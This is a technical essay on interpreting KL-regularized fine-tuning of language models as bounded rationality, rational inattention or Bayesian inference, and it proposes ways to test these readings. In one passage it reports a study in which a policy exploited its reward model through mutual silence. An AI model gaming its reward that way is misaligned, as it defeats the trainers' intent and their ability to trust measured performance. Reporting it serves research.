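*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) makes the penalty on deliberation more concrete by treating deliberation as random search. The agent draws options from its default distribution until one falls in a target set. If the set has probability p, this takes 1/p draws on average, and the penalty is β times the logarithm of that number. For example, if a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the logarithm is 6.9 nats. This is also the KL divergence from the reference if the policy gives only correct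 answers and keeps their relative probabilities.

With graded rewards, the agent accepts a response with probability exp[(r − r_max)/β], where r_max is the highest reward. This is the rejection sampling described earlier, and it produces the tilted optimum exactly. But the logarithm of the number of draws is now larger than the KL divergence:

log(average draws) = KL(q || ρ) + (r_max − average reward under q)/β

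The table applies this to the four-answer example.

| | Share accepted | Average draws | Log of average draws | KL to the reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β = 1 | 28% | 3.5 | 1.26 | 0.20 |
| β = 0.5 | 12% | 8.3 | 2.12 | 0.80 |
| β = 0.1 | 5% | 20 | 3.00 | 2.99 |

Multiplying the equation by β and rearranging shows that the maximum of J is r_max minus β times the log of the average number of draws. At β = 1 that is 2 − 1.26, or 0.74, the maximum found earlier. In this account, the agent falls short of the highest reward only because good responses are hard to find. The search depends only on the total probability of the acceptable responses, not on how many responses are possible.

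The logarithm is harder to justify as a measure of effort. Computation usually grows in proportion to the number of draws, but the theory counts going from 1 draw to 2 as the same effort as going from 1,000 to 2,000. A logarithm makes more sense when the agent can search in stages and check each one. Finding one option in 100 takes about 100 draws in a single search, but about 20 in two stages that each narrow the options by a factor of 10. However, Ortega and Braun also give a numerical example that subtracts 0.02 units of utility for every draw, which makes it best to stop after about 35 draws. They leave the link between their measure of effort and an algorithm's time and memory to future work.

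They also suggest that 1/β acts like the number of draws when an agent keeps the best option it has seen. The match is exact if an option's utility is the logarithm of the fraction of default draws it beats, but it can be poor for other utilities. With the normally distributed rewards used earlier for best-of-n sampling, going from 4 draws to 1,000 raised 1/β only from about 1.0 to 3.2. Their general theorem guarantees close agreement only for large numbers of draws, when both rules almost always pick the top option.

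### When the prior is also a choice

Economists have a similar formula for an agent that doesn't know what its options are worth and has to pay to find out. This theory is called rational inattention. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, prove that the agent's best strategy picks option i with a probability proportional to

P₀(i) · exp(v(i)/λ)

where v(i) is the option's actual payoff and λ is the price of information. This looks like the tilted optimum with λ in place of β. However, P₀(i) is the agent's average probability of picking i across all the situations it might face, and the agent chooses these averages as part of its strategy. The cost is the average KL divergence from P₀, which is called mutual information.

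Letting an agent choose its prior, instead of fixing it, can change behaviour a lot. Suppose option a gives a reward of 1 in 80% of situations, option b gives 1 in the rest, and the other option always gives 0. With a fixed 50:50 prior and β = 1, the tilted optimum assigns 73% probability to the rewarded option in both kinds of situation. A rationally inattentive agent with λ = 1 gathers no information and always picks a, so it is right 80% of the time. At λ = 0.5 it gathers some information, and picks a 98% of the time when a is rewarded and 53% of the time when b is.

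The tilted optimum assigns nonzero probability to every option that the reference can produce, but a rationally inattentive agent may never choose some of those options. Fine-tuning keeps the reference fixed instead of optimizing it along with the policy. KL-regularized fine-tuning therefore corresponds to Ortega and Braun's theory rather than to rational inattention.

### From the theory to a trained model

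Calling a fine-tuned model boundedly rational in Ortega and Braun's sense requires assuming that its objective has the form they use, that training reaches the optimum, and that β represents a real limit of the model.

The objective has the bounded-rationality form when β is positive and the training code computes the KL penalty correctly. This is true of ordinary PPO, but not of runs without a penalty or GRPO runs whose k3 loss or rescaled rewards change the target.

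Training doesn't reliably reach the optimum, at least in the small models where researchers have been able to check. Zhao and colleagues' PPO policies missed their targets, and GX-Chen and colleagues' runs ended with different odds between two equally rewarded numbers.

β isn't a limit of the model either, because the trainers choose it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes how hard this choice can be. When the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, it overrode a fixed penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all. The researchers instead gave the policy a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The policy, which played a teacher, spent much of its budget early on switching to a pattern of mutual silence that exploited the reward model and cost little to continue. Silence was expensive in nats, but a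 blank line takes no more computation to generate than any other token.

A trained model also doesn't repeat the search each time someone uses it, because training has already done it. On the problem that takes rejection sampling about 1,000 draws, a model trained to answer correctly almost every time needs about one. The network performs the same number of operations per token whatever β was used in training.

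The theory still describes what the trainers ask for, however badly training goes. They specify the trade-off a bounded agent would make between reward and distance from a default.

### Habit or evidence?

Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading uses the same formula but implies a different ideal. A bounded agent always does better with a lower β, and any randomness left in its choices reflects limited resources. In the Bayesian reading, β sets how much weight the evidence gets, so a value that is too low produces false confidence. At β = 1 in the four-answer example, the optimum gives the best answer, D, 18% of the time. That may be exactly right for a Bayesian, whereas a bounded agent would always give D if it had the resources.

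Critics of the Bayesian reading object that people usually want the best response, not a random draw from a distribution of good ones. Someone who wants ten different samples could reward each for differing from the others, which promotes variety more directly than staying close to web text does. On this view, the KL penalty is a practical tool that keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes so that the reward model stays accurate. This doesn't support the bounded reading, which treats the penalty as a measure of search effort rather than protection against a faulty reward.

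Defenders reply that people may never be able to give reliable feedback on hard questions, such as whether a complicated claim is true, in which case staying close to the original data would remain important. And if the goal is a model that predicts the world well, it is natural to condition its distribution on some evidence. The reply is less convincing for a model that acts in an environment. The responses of a search engine or a user aren't the model's own choices, so matching a distribution over text is no longer the same as choosing well.

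The Bayesian and bounded-rationality readings differ on what a model is for, so measuring its distance from the tilted optimum can't settle which is right. But a large distance is a problem for both, because the trained policy is then neither the Bayesian posterior nor the bounded agent's best choice.

### The bounded pragmatic speaker

*Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers* (Nguyen, 2023) combines the two readings into a model of communication. A speaker wants a listener to infer an intention, such as giving a concise and faithful summary. With unlimited computing power and a perfect model of the listener, the speaker could check every possible utterance. A bounded speaker instead uses a "base speaker" to propose plausible utterances and a "theory-of-mind listener" to predict how well each would convey the intention. The probability of an utterance is proportional to its probability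 under the base speaker times the probability that the theory-of-mind listener infers the intention from it.

If the reference model is the base speaker and exp(r/β) is the listener, their product is the tilted optimum, and fine-tuning approximates it by variational inference. *CRAFT* (2026) extends the framework to several speakers who each have partial information.

Nguyen also compares fine-tuning to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of fast and slow thinking. The reference and the reward model together form a slow system, since sampling from their product takes a lot of computation. Training "caches" its conclusions in a fast system, the fine-tuned model. Nguyen takes this as a sign that fine-tuned models and humans think in similar ways, because the same framework explains the behaviour of both reasonably well.

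That conclusion goes beyond the mathematics. Nguyen first shows that any language model counts as a bounded pragmatic speaker, by using the model itself as both the base speaker and the listener. A framework that fits every language model can't show that a particular one thinks like a person. The fit also holds only for the most likely response, because using the model in both roles multiplies its distribution by itself, which makes it more concentrated. In the four-answer example, the reference's probabilities would change from 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% to 68%, 25%, 6% and 1%.

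The theory-of-mind interpretation also makes β hard to explain. Halving β squares exp(r/β), so the "listener" becomes much more decisive even though the reward model is unchanged. Nguyen concedes that the reward function is a limited listener, because it can score how well a response conveys the intended meaning but can't predict which other meanings a reader might infer.

The framework is more useful for diagnosing failures. Nguyen lists three possible causes: a base speaker that rarely proposes the best utterance, an inaccurate listener, and a poor inference algorithm. These correspond to the reference, the reward and the training method in fine-tuning. If selecting among samples from the reference gives a higher J than the trained policy, with the same reward and β, the training method is at fault. Asking people to choose among the same samples tests the reward.

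### One β for many prompts

As shown earlier, almost any policy behaves as if it were maximizing some reward with some β, provided we may choose the reward afterwards. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about optimality in general in a footnote. A model can therefore fit this description even if training did not reach the optimum for the configured β.

The bounded-rationality description makes a testable claim only if the reward is fixed in advance and one β explains behaviour across many prompts. In the earlier plot of log-ratios against rewards, the fitted β for each prompt is 1/slope. Suppose a reward gap of 1 shifts the log-odds by 4 on one prompt and by 0.5 on another. The fitted values are then 0.25 and 2, so no single β explains both. If the slopes agree, the next test is to double the configured β, which should halve every slope, even if the fitted β is several times larger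 than the configured one.

A shared β is a stronger assumption than it may seem. Suppose the true penalty on each prompt is some increasing function f of the KL divergence. As long as f doesn't flatten out too quickly, the best policy is still a tilted reference, with β equal to f′(KL), the marginal penalty per nat. If the penalty were 0.001·exp(KL), the effective β would be about 0.003 on a prompt where the policy moved 1 nat and 0.15 where it moved 5. Matějka and McKay note the same issue for rational inattention. An agent with a fixed penalty per unit of information and one with a fixed capacity can behave alike in a single choice problem, but they respond differently when the stakes change.

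Their paper also suggests a test that doesn't require numerical rewards. They prove that choice probabilities have their logit form if and only if the odds meet two conditions. In fine-tuning terms, the first is that changing the reward of a third response doesn't affect the odds between two others. The second is that the odds between two equally rewarded responses don't depend on the reward they share. Researchers could check both conditions by training copies of a model on the same prompt with different rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues' runs already seem to count against the second condition, since those odds differed between runs even when the reward stayed the same.

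No well-known study seems to fit a single β to a language model's responses across many prompts, though a less visible one may exist. Liu and colleagues come closest to testing changes in the penalty, by mixing a tuned model with its reference. Their test can't detect a constant error in β, but that doesn't matter for an as-if description, which allows the fitted and configured values to differ.

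*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) fits a cognitive model to language models, including open models at different stages of reinforcement learning. But its parameters measure how a speaker weighs being informative, being kind and appearing to be both, not the penalty for departing from a reference distribution. The Kempner Institute's *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* reports that these values shifted most early in training, and that the choice of base model had more persistent effects than the choice of feedback data or training method. Either a strong pull towards the reference or stopping training early could explain this.

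### Same choices, different processes

Even a perfect fit with one β wouldn't show how a model arrives at its responses. An agent that draws responses from the reference and rejects most of them produces the tilted optimum. So does an agent that examines every possible response, adds random noise from an extreme-value distribution to log ρ(y) + r(y)/β, and picks the highest total. The second agent's preferences are noisy, but its computing power isn't limited. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that, for any one prior, a rationally inattentive agent with a suitable information cost can match the choice probabilities of any model that adds random noise to utilities. We therefore can't tell from choices alone whether an agent is inattentive or has variable tastes.

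Evidence about how a model reaches its answers would have to come from the work it does. If it searched by drawing random responses from the reference until one succeeded, it would need twice as many draws, on average, for a prompt the reference solves half as often. An ordinary fine-tuned model doesn't make these draws when it answers. A model that reasons at length may do part of this work by drafting and rejecting solutions within a single response, and researchers could count whether it tries more of them on harder problems. However, the KL penalty doesn't measure that work. If the reference also writes long responses full of abandoned attempts, imitating them adds few nats to the KL divergence, however much computation they take.

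### Is the shortfall a second bound?

A defender of the bounded reading could say that the distance between a trained model and the tilted optimum is a sign of bounded rationality. On this view, the KL penalty is one limit, and the finite number of training steps, samples and parameters is another.

Part of Ortega and colleagues' own argument supports this reply. They say a bounded agent pursues its utility until something interrupts it, and an observer can then describe the result as a trade-off between utility and the cost of thinking. They reject the idea that the agent itself calculates the best trade-off, because that is another optimization problem, usually a harder one, with thinking costs of its own. Accounting for those costs creates yet another problem, and so on without end.

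By this reasoning, the KL penalty in fine-tuning is part of the goal rather than a limit on achieving it. J is the training objective, so reaching the tilted optimum would be complete success. The limit is whatever stops training before that point. Bounded rationality therefore arguably describes the shortfall from the optimum better than it describes β.

A second bound can explain any result, because for any trained policy we can invent a penalty large enough to rule out every other policy. The explanation is testable only if we specify the penalty before looking at the policy.

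The simplest version is that training follows the right path but stops too soon. Take the multiplicative updates described earlier, for which stopping early without a penalty is equivalent to choosing a larger β. With a penalty, the policy starts at the reference and its log-ratio changes at the rate

d/dt log[π(y)/ρ(y)] = r(y) − β·log[π(y)/ρ(y)] + constant

where t is the step size times the number of steps and the constant is the same for every response. The solution is a tilted reference at every moment, with an effective β of

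β_eff = β / (1 − e^(−βt))

| Configured β | β_eff at t = 2 | β_eff at t = 20 | β_eff at t = 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.055 | 0.012 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.051 | 0.0055 |

If this version is right, estimating t from one run should be enough to predict the effective β of every run with the same schedule and a different penalty. In a short run, changing the configured β from 0.1 to 0.001 should make almost no difference. Longer training should bring the policy closer to the optimum, so J should keep rising, which researchers can check without knowing Z.

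Liu and colleagues' results bear on the first prediction. At t = 20, lowering the configured β from 0.1 to 0.01 would only halve the effective β, so a mixture that assumed a tenfold change would greatly overshoot the retrained model. Their mixtures generally agreed with models retrained at β as low as 0.01, which suggests that early stopping wasn't the main limit in those runs, but win rates are too coarse to rule that out.

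Other results are harder to explain by early stopping alone. On this path, two equally rewarded responses keep their reference odds at every moment, so stopping early can't cause the collapse that GX-Chen and colleagues observed. More training doesn't always help, either. For d'Aliberti and colleagues' smallest model, trained without a penalty, extra steps barely changed accuracy, while training on stored solutions raised it substantially. The network was therefore limited by how it learned from its samples rather than by a shortage of steps or parameters.

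A defender could add these effects to the second bound, for example by assuming that the learning algorithm tends to reinforce common answers. That may well describe training correctly, but its predictions would come from the update rule and the sampling noise. For the bounded-rationality reading to add anything, it would need to predict the distribution of a new run, at a new β, better than a description of those mechanisms alone.
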